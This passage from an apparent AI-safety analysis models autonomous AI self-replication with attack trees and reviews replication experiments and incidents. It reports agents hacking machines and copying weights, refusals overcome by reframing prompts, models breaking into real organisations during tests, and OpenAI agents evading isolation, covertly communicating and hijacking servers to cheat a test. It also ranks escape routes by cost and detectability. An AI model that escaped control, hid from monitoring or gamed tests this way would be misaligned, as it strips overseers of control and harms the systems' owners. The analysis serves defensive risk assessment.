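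The order of steps matters when the question involves time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent needs three hours to obtain weights and five to obtain compute. If it can do both at once, it needs five hours. If it must obtain compute first, it needs eight. A defender who takes six hours to respond would be too late in the first case but in time in the second. Order also matters when the result of an earlier step can be lost. Mantel and Probst describe an attacker who learns a key that the system then replaces before the attacker uses it. For replication, a hosting company might close an account after the agent has paid but before it has copied anything.

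A sequential AND can easily be too strict. In the version that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define, every leaf under an earlier child must finish before any leaf under a later child begins. Placing $K$ last, because a population must exist before it can survive anything, would therefore rule out an agent that arranges backup machines before starting its first copy, as a careful agent might. If a tree combines sequential gates with shared leaves, an extra step can also turn a successful attack into an unsuccessful one. The tree is then no longer coherent, and its minimal attacks no longer determine all the others. Plain AND nodes are the better default for a tree meant to find substitutes, with a sequential AND only where a different order would change the answer.

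## What replication experiments show about required and replaceable steps

An analyst who draws a replication tree partly guesses which steps an agent needs and which it can replace, and experiments can check some of those guesses. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* follows a single route furthest of these experiments. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published it in May 2026. The agents took over another machine ($M$) and installed a model there, but they never had to earn money, rent anything or survive a shutdown.

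### Breaking in and copying

In a standard run, the agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, copy a model onto it and get the model to answer a request. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt. The versions mostly differed in how they presented the task (for example, as a security contest or a safety evaluation) and in how much they told the agent about what to copy.

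The researchers deliberately made the targets easy to break into. Each was a web application with one common kind of flaw and no defences around it. Exploiting the flaw exposed login details for the whole machine. The prompt named the target, which already had the graphics processors that a large model needs.

The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

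The researchers tracked eight milestones. The agent had to find the application, obtain the login details, log in and gain full control of the machine. It then had to find the model files, get the weights onto the target, start the model and get a reply from it. The table shows how many runs reached three of these milestones against the first target, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task.

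| Model | Runs without refusal | Full control of target | Weights on target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
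| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only 2. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs. Since Opus 4 already broke in every time, all of this improvement came in the steps after the break-in.

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring how often attempts succeed, but refusals still matter for a population, because a copy that refuses the task makes no further copies. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. Refusal is not a dependable obstacle, however, because the same model never refused in 114 runs against the second target, and the researchers found that presenting the task differently could overcome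 refusals.

### Where the runs failed

In the replication tree, the first four milestones belong to $M$ and the next two to obtaining weights. More of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed after the break-in than before it. Of its 47 runs, 30 gained full control of the target (64%), 12 went on to find the model files (26%), and 9 transferred the weights (19%), all of which then produced a working copy.

Much of this loss came from how the researchers set up the test. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent that broke in had to start a second agent, without the earlier text, to do the copying. No second agent started in 15 of the 30 runs that gained control. In the remaining 15, the second agent succeeded 9 times. If a second agent had started in all 30 runs and succeeded at the same rate, the overall success rate would have been 38% instead of 19%. Starting a second agent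 does not belong in the replication tree, because the Claude and GPT models did the whole job in one session.

Other models failed at other points. Opus 4 found the model files in 35 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 started the model in 26 runs and got a reply in 6. Qwen3.6-27B transferred the weights in 27 runs, then failed to start the model in 11 of them. A low pass rate therefore shows where a particular model with particular tools tends to fail, not that the step is a bottleneck in the tree's sense. The researchers attribute most failures of the copying agents to running out of room for text or to transfers that took too long, and better tools might fix both.

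The replication tree has no leaf for starting the model and getting a reply. It assumes that an agent with the weights and a machine can make them work together. That assumption failed for GPT-5, which transferred the weights in 20 runs but failed to start the model in any of them. An analyst could account for this by adding an installation leaf under the root. This leaf would be a second bottleneck alongside $K$, since all six minimal attacks need it.

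Defenders could do little to exploit this bottleneck, though. The software is freely available and companies install it routinely, so the main obstacle is the agent's skill, which is improving. GPT-5.4 started the model in 12 of the 29 runs in which it transferred the weights.

### Steps that agents replaced

The results for the second target show that a list of milestones can contain an OR node, even though it looks like one long AND node. In 114 runs, Qwen3.5-122B logged in to the machine 90 times (79%) but gained full control of it 107 times (94%), so it gained control without logging in at least 17 times. It could do this because a flaw in the application let it run commands directly. Against the first target, no model gained control more often than it logged in, so logging in looked indispensable there.

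*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports a 119% pass rate from logging in to gaining control at the second target. A pass rate above 100% means that more runs reached the later milestone than the earlier one, so the earlier milestone cannot be a precondition for the later one.

GPT-5.1 found the model files in 78 runs but gained control of the target in only 77. It could find the files without controlling the target because they were on its starting machine, where it could look for them at any time. The two steps could happen in either order, but a working copy required both.

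Agents also sometimes downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the starting machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often, even though the prompts for Claude asked it to use the weights on its own machine. A defender watching only for large files leaving the starting machine would have missed these downloads, but could have seen about 119 gigabytes arrive at the target whichever source the agent used.

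These substitutions are small compared with those in the replication tree. No agent had to choose between renting a machine and taking one over, or between earning money and stealing it.

### Copies that make further copies

A population can only grow if its copies can repeat the process. To test whether they can, the researchers saved machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and started new runs from them against new targets. They call each move to a new machine a hop. The success rate was 19% at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

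The decline came after the break-in. The share of runs that gained full control rose from 64% at the first hop to 94% at the second and 96% at the third, but the share of those runs that produced a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. The copies may have been worse at the job than the original, but each hop also used different targets, so the cause cannot be determined from these figures.

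The researchers launched each of those attacks themselves. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different kind of flaw each time, and each copy received the original prompt and continued from there. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that the process can run unattended, but one chain is too little evidence to estimate how often it would succeed.

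The copies in this chain did not have to search for victims, because the researchers had configured each machine to point to the next target. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable processors and that an agent can reach and break into. $M$ is therefore better understood as an AND node whose children are finding a suitable machine and breaking into it, of which the experiment tested only the second.

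### When the agent already has access

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, from researchers at Fudan University in China, does not test the break-in. The researchers gave 32 AI systems credentials for a service, modelled on Google's cloud, that allocated each system a new machine on request. Each system then had to copy its own weights and software to the new machine and start them. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the systems built on Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Large succeeded in 70% of trials.

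This is direct evidence about $O$, but only for models whose weights are in a folder the agent can read. It is also evidence about a small part of $R$, because requesting a machine from a provider resembles renting one, except that nobody had to pay.

The gap between this 70% and the 19% for Qwen3.5-122B can't be attributed to the difficulty of breaking in alone, because the models, tools and file sizes differ too much between the two experiments to isolate one step. Even after gaining full control of the first target in Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen3.6-27B and 83% for Opus 4.6.

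The Fudan researchers also drew the plan behind each successful run as a tree, with self-replication at the top and procedures and sub-procedures beneath it. The trees had 30.5 nodes on average. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B began with a vague three-step plan and filled in the details over 32 rounds of reasoning as it learned about its surroundings. These trees resemble attack trees, but each records one agent's plan for one route, so it doesn't show alternatives. An analyst would have to compare many of them to find substitute steps.

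Another of their scenarios comes closer to testing $K$. The researchers instructed systems to avoid termination, and some did. But no defender was looking for the copies, so the result is little evidence that they could survive a determined search.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models to see whether agents make copies without being told to. In one scenario, each agent had to keep an online service fast while demand rose. The agent already had access to a cluster of machines and could add copies of its own service with an ordinary management command. Adding some copies was reasonable, so the researchers also measured how often agents added more than the task required.

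Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in all ten trials, so a plain success rate would not distinguish them. But Qwen2.5-72B added 66 copies in total and exceeded the requirement every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 added 20 and never exceeded it. More than half of the models tested markedly tended to make too many copies.

Explicit prohibitions worked better on some models than on others. When the researchers forbade agents to consume the cluster's resources, o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 100% to 0%. Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial, though never too many.

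These results are better evidence of how likely an agent is to attempt replication than of how likely it is to succeed. The agents had permission to use the cluster, and the cluster's software did the copying, so a model that added too many copies of a service did not show that it could obtain weights or take over a machine by itself.

### Untested branches and a cautious verdict

None of these three experiments required an agent to earn money ($E$), steal it ($S$) or pay for a machine, and none included an active defender against the copies. They therefore did not test most of the rental route or $K$, the tree's only bottleneck.

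RepliBench, a collection of tests from 2025, includes obtaining resources and persisting on a machine, but scores them as separate tasks. Given ten tries per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 task groups. Passing the parts separately is weaker evidence than completing a whole attack, because an AND node requires all of them to succeed in the same attempt.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help an AI escape human control. Three of the authors judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, how much of the ability it covered, and whether its results would hold outside the test. They then rated the evidence from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible", using "speculative" for evidence that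 is very weak or in unresolved conflict. These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

They rate autonomous replication as "speculative", the label their rules give when the evidence is evenly split. They based this on two studies, counting the Fudan experiment as weak evidence that current models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. They also note that neither study showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

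The label "autonomous replication" makes the two studies seem to conflict more than they do. An agent can be good at copying itself onto a machine it already has access to and still fail at other parts of replication. How much those failures matter depends on whether the failed steps have substitutes, and a single verdict on autonomous replication doesn't include that information.

The verdict also covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess Palisade's experiment. Including it might raise the verdict to "weakly plausible", since even the original two studies would earn that label under more generous scoring. A much stronger label seems unlikely, because Palisade's targets were artificial too. The reviewers add that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

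### Agents that left their test environments

Accidents during testing have provided some of the missing realism. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models working on hacking exercises broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and for most of each run they treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident with Claude Opus 4.6. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, each incident involved a single Claude instance, with no coordination between agents.

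These incidents are good evidence for the break-in part of $M$. Nobody had built the systems to be easy targets, yet basic techniques were enough to break in, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The incidents are also some evidence about finding targets. In one, a model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. However, it was trying to finish the exercise, not to find a machine that could run a large model, and such machines are much rarer.

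In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package. This required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for the number, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that worked. One run is weak evidence that earning or stealing money is hard for an agent. It is more useful as an example of how an unexpected substitute can make a failed step unnecessary.

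The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site's security systems automatically removed it. Each system ran a copy of a small program, not a copy of Claude. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger intrusion that is somewhat relevant to $K$. During training, OpenAI's agents had found ways around their isolation and were sharing discoveries on an improvised message board. After the agents caused an outage, the security team began a clean-up on 5 July 2026. The team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the board. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. An alert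 on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the test runs.

The agents therefore recovered from a defensive measure, but a weak one, because the people leading the response did not yet understand that agents were using the service to communicate and reach the internet. The agents were trying to cheat on a difficult test, not to spread, and they depended on models that OpenAI was still running and could stop. To satisfy $K$, copies would have had to keep running elsewhere after OpenAI stopped the originals. As OpenAI describes the intrusion, the agents ran commands on other companies' servers but did not install models there.

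## How costs are assigned to steps and routes

Marking leaves only as possible or impossible doesn't distinguish an hour's work from a year's. An analyst can find out which route an agent would probably prefer, or how much a defence would hinder it, by giving each leaf a cost and passing the costs up the tree. Schneier gave the usual rule in 1999. The cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker must complete all of them. The cost of an OR node is that of its lowest-cost child, because the attacker can choose that one.

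The costs below for the replication tree are invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| Leaf | Cost |
|---|---|
| **O**: copy its own weights | 8 |
| **P**: use public weights | 1 |
| **R**: rent machines | 2 |
| **E**: earn money | 5 |
| **S**: steal money | 4 |
| **M**: take over machines | 9 |
| **K**: survive shutdowns | 3 |

Working upwards from the leaves gives:

$$\text{money} = \min(5,4) = 4$$
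$$\text{rent and pay} = 2 + 4 = 6$$
$$\text{compute} = \min(6,9) = 6$$
$$\text{weights} = \min(8,1) = 1$$
$$\text{root} = 1 + 6 + 3 = 10$$

The cheapest route is therefore $\{P,R,S,K\}$, in which the agent uses public weights on machines that it rents with stolen money. The six minimal attacks cost:

| | Rent with earned money | Rent with stolen money | Take over machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights | 18 | 17 | 20 |
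| Public weights | 11 | 10 | 13 |

Which route is cheapest depends on only three comparisons. Public weights cost less than the agent's own, stealing money costs less than earning it, and renting machines with stolen money costs less than taking over machines. The cost of $K$ doesn't affect the choice, because every route includes it.

This is useful because an analyst can often compare steps without knowing the exact figures. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) reject the common belief that narrower steps are easier to measure. A company may know how often thieves skim bank cards but not how often they use one particular skimming technique. Their method therefore accepts figures for broader steps and comparisons between steps, and looks for values that fit them all. Replication data have the same limitation. The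 three hops in Palisade's unattended demonstration took about 54 minutes each, but that figure combines breaking in, copying the weights and starting the model.

### When the rule gives a consistent answer

The analyst could also have listed all six attacks, added up the cost of each and picked the lowest. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that the two methods agree if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Writing $\triangle$ for the AND rule and $\triangledown$ for the OR rule, this means that for any values $x$, $y$ and $z$,

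$$x \mathbin{\triangle} (y \mathbin{\triangledown} z) = (x \mathbin{\triangle} y) \mathbin{\triangledown} (x \mathbin{\triangle} z)$$

The rules for combining costs at AND and OR nodes must not depend on the order or grouping of the children. Adding costs at AND nodes and taking the minimum at OR nodes meets this condition, and also satisfies $x + \min(y,z) = \min(x+y,\,x+z)$. For example, paying 2 for a machine plus the cheaper of 5 and 4 is the same as paying the cheaper of 7 and 6. An analyst can therefore find the cheapest route through a large tree without first listing every route.

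Mauw and Oostdijk's counterexample is the total cost of defence. A defender can stop one attack by denying whichever step costs least to deny, so the AND rule takes the minimum. To stop several attacks, the defender has to stop each one, so the OR rule adds the costs. Taking a minimum does not distribute over addition, even though both rules seem reasonable.

Suppose an agent needs a machine and either of two sets of weights. Denying the machine costs the defender 3, and denying each set of weights costs 5. The compact tree gives $\min(3,\,5+5) = 3$. The expanded tree, which lists the two attacks separately, gives $\min(3,5) + \min(3,5) = 6$. The two trees describe the same attacks, but the expanded one counts the 3 for the machine twice.

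The compact tree gives the right answer here because each leaf appears in it only once. An analyst can avoid depending on how the tree is drawn by calculating the cost of each blocking set directly, counting each denial once.

### How substitutes limit a defence

With costs attached, an analyst can measure what a defender gains by denying a leaf.

| Leaf denied | Cheapest remaining route | Its cost | Increase |
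|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | none | | unlimited |
| $P$ | $\{O,R,S,K\}$ | 17 | 7 |
| $R$ | $\{P,M,K\}$ | 13 | 3 |
| $S$ | $\{P,R,E,K\}$ | 11 | 1 |
| $O$, $E$ or $M$ | $\{P,R,S,K\}$ | 10 | 0 |

A defence aimed at one leaf can raise the agent's cost no higher than that of the cheapest route that avoids the leaf. Making rental impossible therefore achieves no more than raising its cost from 2 to 5, because taking over machines also costs 5. Further obstacles to renting don't raise the agent's cost unless the defender also makes takeovers harder. Denying $P$ would achieve more, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

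Schneier shows the same limit with the safe. If the attacker has no special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe the owner for \$20,000. Paying the owner more might raise the necessary bribe to \$80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to \$60,000, presumably because hiring thugs to threaten the owner would then be cheaper than the bribe.

The increases in the table can't be added together. Denying $E$ alone adds nothing and denying $S$ alone adds 1, but denying both adds 3 because the agent can no longer pay rent. Denying both $R$ and $S$ adds 3 instead of 4, because the two denials close the same routes. Ranking single leaves can be misleading, since denying $M$ adds nothing on its own but stops every attack when $R$ is denied too.

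### What cost means for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the cost of a step includes money, computing time, elapsed time and the risk of detection.

Money is an awkward measure for this tree because $E$ and $S$ bring money in, so their costs could be negative. An attack that took over machines and also earned money would then cost less than one that only took over machines. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use costs that are never negative, so extra steps can't lower an attack's cost, and at least one of the lowest-cost attacks is always minimal. The invented costs therefore make more sense as computing effort, including the effort of finding paid work or stealing money.

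Computing costs some agents more than others. An agent running on its developer's machines may use them at no cost to itself until somebody stops it, while a copy on a rented server has to pay for every hour.

The measures also follow different rules:

| Measure | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing effort | sum | lowest |
| Elapsed time, one step after another | sum | lowest |
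| Elapsed time, all steps at once | highest | lowest |
| Skill | highest | lowest |

The skill needed at an AND node is the highest needed for any of its steps, because an agent that can manage the hardest step can also manage the easier ones. Exposure is harder to combine. Adding up the occasions on which somebody might notice the agent may understate it, because two odd events at one company may attract attention that neither would attract alone.

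Adding the measures into one total would require an exchange rate between them, such as how much money a day is worth. No single rate fits every agent, because an agent that expects to be shut down tomorrow has more reason to pay for speed than one that nobody is looking for. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, add that many measures, such as technical difficulty, are only ranked on scales like low, medium and high, and these ranks are hard to convert into money.

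These totals also assume that the agent chooses its route in advance. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) calculates the maximum cost and the expected cost of an adaptive attacker's strategy separately.

### Budgets and Pareto fronts

A budget is the simplest way to add a second consideration. Schneier suggests ignoring attacks that cost more than \$100,000 if the contents of the safe are worth no more than that. In the replication tree, an agent with a budget of 12 has two routes, both using public weights and rented machines. An agent with a budget of 9 has none.

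Fila and Wideł instead keep the measures separate and discard a route only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The routes that remain form a Pareto front. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leaves also take time and give people chances to notice the agent:

| | $O$ | $P$ | $R$ | $E$ | $S$ | $M$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
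| Chances to notice | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If the agent takes the steps one after another, the totals are:

| Route | Cost | Days | Chances to notice | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{P,R,S,K\}$ | 10 | 9 | 9 | yes |
| $\{P,R,E,K\}$ | 11 | 23 | 4 | yes |
| $\{P,M,K\}$ | 13 | 5 | 6 | yes |
| $\{O,R,S,K\}$ | 17 | 12 | 14 | no |
| $\{O,R,E,K\}$ | 18 | 26 | 9 | no |
| $\{O,M,K\}$ | 20 | 8 | 11 | no |

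Public weights are better than the agent's own on every measure, which eliminates all three routes with $O$. Of the other three, stealing money suits an agent that is short of resources, taking over machines suits one in a hurry, and earning money suits one that wants to avoid notice. A defender who looked only at cost would prepare for theft and might miss the other two routes.

Leaving out a measure can remove a route from the Pareto front. Stealing money is cheaper and faster than earning it, so earning it is on the front only because it attracts less notice.

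A Pareto front can also compare a defender's spending with the attacker's cost. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) assume that the defender acts first and that the attacker then picks the cheapest attack still open. In one of their examples, the attacker can choose between an attack costing 5, which the defender can block for 4, and an attack costing 10, which the defender can block for 8. Spending 4 raises the attacker's cost from 5 to 10, and spending 12 stops both attacks. Spending 8 to block only the more expensive attack leaves the attacker's cost at 5.

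For the replication tree, suppose that denying $O$ costs the defender 2, $S$ 3, $R$ 4, $E$ 5, $M$ 6 and $K$ 20, and that nobody can deny $P$. The front then has four points:

| Defender spends | Leaves denied | Agent's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 |
| 3 | $S$ | 11 |
| 4 | $R$ | 13 |
| 10 | $R$ and $M$ | none |

A defender with a budget of 9 can do no better than one with a budget of 4, because the extra money helps only when it is enough to close the second route to compute as well.

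### Paying once or paying every time

When a leaf serves several branches, the analyst has to decide whether the attacker pays for it once or once per branch. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then enter a locked office. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for \$30 or use a forged badge. At the office door, the intruder can follow an employee in for \$80 or use a forged badge. A badge costs \$100 to forge.

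Using the bottom-up rule, which takes the cheaper option at each barrier, gives \$110. But if the intruder can reuse one badge to open both barriers, the cost is only \$100, so \$110 is correct only if the intruder needs a new badge each time.

Mauw and Oostdijk's definition of an attack, known as multiset semantics, counts the cost of the badge at each barrier, for a total of \$110. Set semantics counts it once, for a total of \$100. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* treats the choice between the two as a way for the analyst to specify whether attackers can reuse resources.

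Whether a repeated step is counted once or each time it appears can change which attack seems cheapest, and so where a defender looks. *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) gives the example of a thief who can obtain a bank customer's username and password with one phishing message. Counting the phishing twice makes online theft cost 210, so the cheapest attack appears to be filming the customer's PIN at a cash machine and stealing the card, for 165. Counting it once lowers the cost of online theft to 140, less than that of stealing the card.

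Plain bottom-up calculation fails here because one cost for each barrier is too little information. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg instead record the lowest cost of passing neither barrier (\$0), only the turnstile (\$30), only the door (\$80) or both (\$100). The number of combinations doubles with every further barrier, which helps explain why shared leaves can make the calculation so slow. Some measures, such as skill, don't have this problem. Counting a step twice doesn't change the skill result, because the higher of two equal values is that same value.

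Many trees need both treatments. *Evil Twins* (Bossuat and Kordy, 2017) describes a student who steals an exam and its solutions from a teacher's laptop. The student has to get into the laptop only once but must save each file separately. Bossuat and Kordy call repeated nodes "clones" if they stand for one action and "twins" if they stand for separate actions, and they number the labels to tell them apart. Treating access to the laptop as one action cuts the calculated time of the fastest attack from 210 minutes to 165.

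A replication tree needs both treatments as soon as the agent wants more than one machine. Money spent on renting one machine can't also be spent on another. *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* uses a logic in which each resource must be used exactly once, which suits resources like money. But a skill or a newly discovered security flaw doesn't run out, and the agent can pass it on to every copy.

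Suppose taking over a machine costs 9, with 7 for discovering a flaw and 2 for exploiting it on each machine. Renting with stolen money costs 6 per machine, and every new machine requires another theft.

| Machines | Rent with stolen money | Take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 60 | 27 |

Renting costs less for one machine, but taking over costs less for two or more. If the agent paid for every step only once, renting would cost 6 and taking over 9, however many machines it needed. If it paid for every step again for each machine, ten machines would cost 60 to rent and 90 to take over. Both simple treatments therefore miss the point at which taking over becomes cheaper.

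However, an agent can reuse a flaw only on machines that have it. In Palisade's demonstration, each target had a different kind of flaw, so the copies couldn't use the same exploit on every target. A defender who repairs a widespread flaw can also force the agent to incur the discovery cost again.

### Harm from attacks that fall short

An agent can do harm without reaching the root goal. For example, Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during testing but did not copy themselves there.

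*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) assigns damage to nodes throughout the tree and adds up the damage at every node an attack reaches. In its example, an attacker can stop a factory's production with a cyberattack that costs 1 and does 200 units of damage. The attacker can instead force a door at a cost of 2 and plant a bomb at a cost of 3, which destroys a robot as well as stopping production and does 310 units of damage in total. Forcing the door does 10 units of damage even if the attack goes no further.

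An attacker with a budget of 3 does the most damage, 210 in total, by launching the cyberattack and also forcing the door. Forcing the door isn't necessary to stop production, so this attack is not minimal. An analyst who cares about damage therefore has to consider attacks with unnecessary steps, which an analyst looking only for ways to reach the root can ignore.

Considering damage as well as cost makes the calculation much harder. On a true tree, finding the lowest-cost route takes one pass. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga prove that deciding whether some attack stays within a given budget and does at least a given amount of damage is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This holds even for a tree with only a root and leaves directly below it. Choosing leaves for such a tree is like packing a bag with a weight limit, where each item has a weight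 (its cost) and a value (its damage). Practical cases can still be manageable. In their experiments, discarding inferior combinations at each node cut the computation from hours to less than a tenth of a second.

Suppose that in the replication tree a self-sustaining population does 40 units of damage, taking over machines does 6 and stealing money does 4. An agent with a budget of 9 can't replicate, but it can do 6 units of damage by taking over machines. With a budget of 17, its most damaging choice is $\{P,M,K\}$ plus a theft that isn't needed for replication.

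Blocking sets that prevent replication equally well can also differ in how much damage they allow. Denying $K$, or both $O$ and $P$, still lets the agent take over machines and steal money, causing up to 10 units of damage. Denying $R$ and $M$ still allows the theft. Only the largest blocking set, $\{M,E,S\}$, prevents all the damage in this example.

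## How probabilities are assigned to steps and routes

A cheap route can still fail most of the time, so an analyst who wants to know how likely replication is must also give each leaf a probability. This is the chance that an agent that tries the step succeeds within the stated period. The values below are invented, like the costs.

| $O$ | $P$ | $R$ | $E$ | $S$ | $M$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
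| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Every result calculated from them is a chance of success given an attempt.

### One route or all of them

An agent may get only one shot, because a failed attempt exposes it. The relevant quantity is then the chance that its best single route works. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a route is the product of its leaves, and the analyst takes the highest product among the minimal attacks:

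$$P_{\text{best}} = \max_{A} \prod_{a \in A} p_a$$

The six routes come out as follows:

| | Rent with earned money | Rent with stolen money | Take over machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Public weights | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.108 |

The route most likely to succeed is $\{P,M,K\}$, with a probability of 0.108. The cheapest route in the cost example, which used stolen money to rent machines, has a probability of 0.072. An analyst who had drawn a single chain, in which the agent copies its own weights and earns the rent, would have reported 0.012.

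An agent that can afford to try everything does better. The relevant quantity for this agent is the chance that at least one route works. With independent steps, the rules are

$$P_{\text{AND}} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

The OR rule works out the chance that every child fails and subtracts it from one. For the replication tree:

$$\text{weights} = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.92$$
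$$\text{money} = 1 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.58$$
$$\text{rent and pay} = 0.5 \times 0.58 = 0.29$$
$$\text{compute} = 1 - 0.71 \times 0.7 = 0.503$$
$$\text{root} = 0.92 \times 0.503 \times 0.4 = 0.185$$

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define this second quantity, the total attack probability, as the sum of the probabilities of all sets of leaves that reach the root, including those that aren't minimal. A set's probability is the chance that its leaves succeed and all others fail. Adding up the 33 successful sets in the replication tree gives the same 0.185.

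Applying the OR rule to the six routes in the table gives 0.257, which is wrong because the rule treats the routes as independent. All of them depend on $K$ and would fail together if the population could not survive shutdowns. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, warn against this mistake and calculate shared nodes directly. Adding the chances at an OR node, which Buldas and colleagues list as the usual rule, is nearly right when all the chances are tiny. Here it would give the agent a 1.1 probability of obtaining weights, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

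Real attackers can often try more than one route but not all of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use a separate "CHOICE" gate for options that rule each other out. Their example is an intruder who can smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but cannot use both without risking exposure. Suppose a replicating agent has to choose between renting machines and taking them over, but can try everything else. If it picks the better option, its chance of obtaining compute is 0.3 instead of 0.503, and its chance of reaching the root is 0.110.

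The two quantities can disagree about which defence is worth having.

| Leaf denied | Best single route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.108 | 0.185 |
| $O$ | 0.108 | 0.181 |
| $E$ | 0.108 | 0.162 |
| $S$ | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| $R$ | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| $M$ | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| $P$ | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| $K$ | 0 | 0 |

Denying $R$ does not reduce the risk from an agent that can try only one route, because its best route does not involve renting, but it removes two fifths of the risk from an agent that tries every route. Denying either $R$ or $M$ alone leaves a chance of about 0.11. Denying both reduces it to zero, because together they form a blocking set.

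### When steps succeed or fail together

These figures assume that the outcomes of the steps are independent. If they are not, the figures can be too high or too low.

| | Independent | All succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Four required steps, each with a chance of 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Four alternatives, each with a chance of 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.1 |

If the outcomes of steps are positively correlated, treating them as independent understates the attacker's chance of success at AND nodes and overstates it at OR nodes. At an AND node the attacker needs every step to succeed, and getting through one makes getting through the others more likely. At an OR node one success is enough, but a fourth option adds nothing if it fails whenever the first three do.

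If a single underlying skill determined success at every step, an agent able to do a harder step could always do the easier ones too. The probability of an AND node would then be the lowest among its children, and that of an OR node the highest. In the replication tree, obtaining weights would have a probability of 0.9, obtaining compute 0.4, and the root 0.4, which is more than twice the root's probability when the steps are independent.

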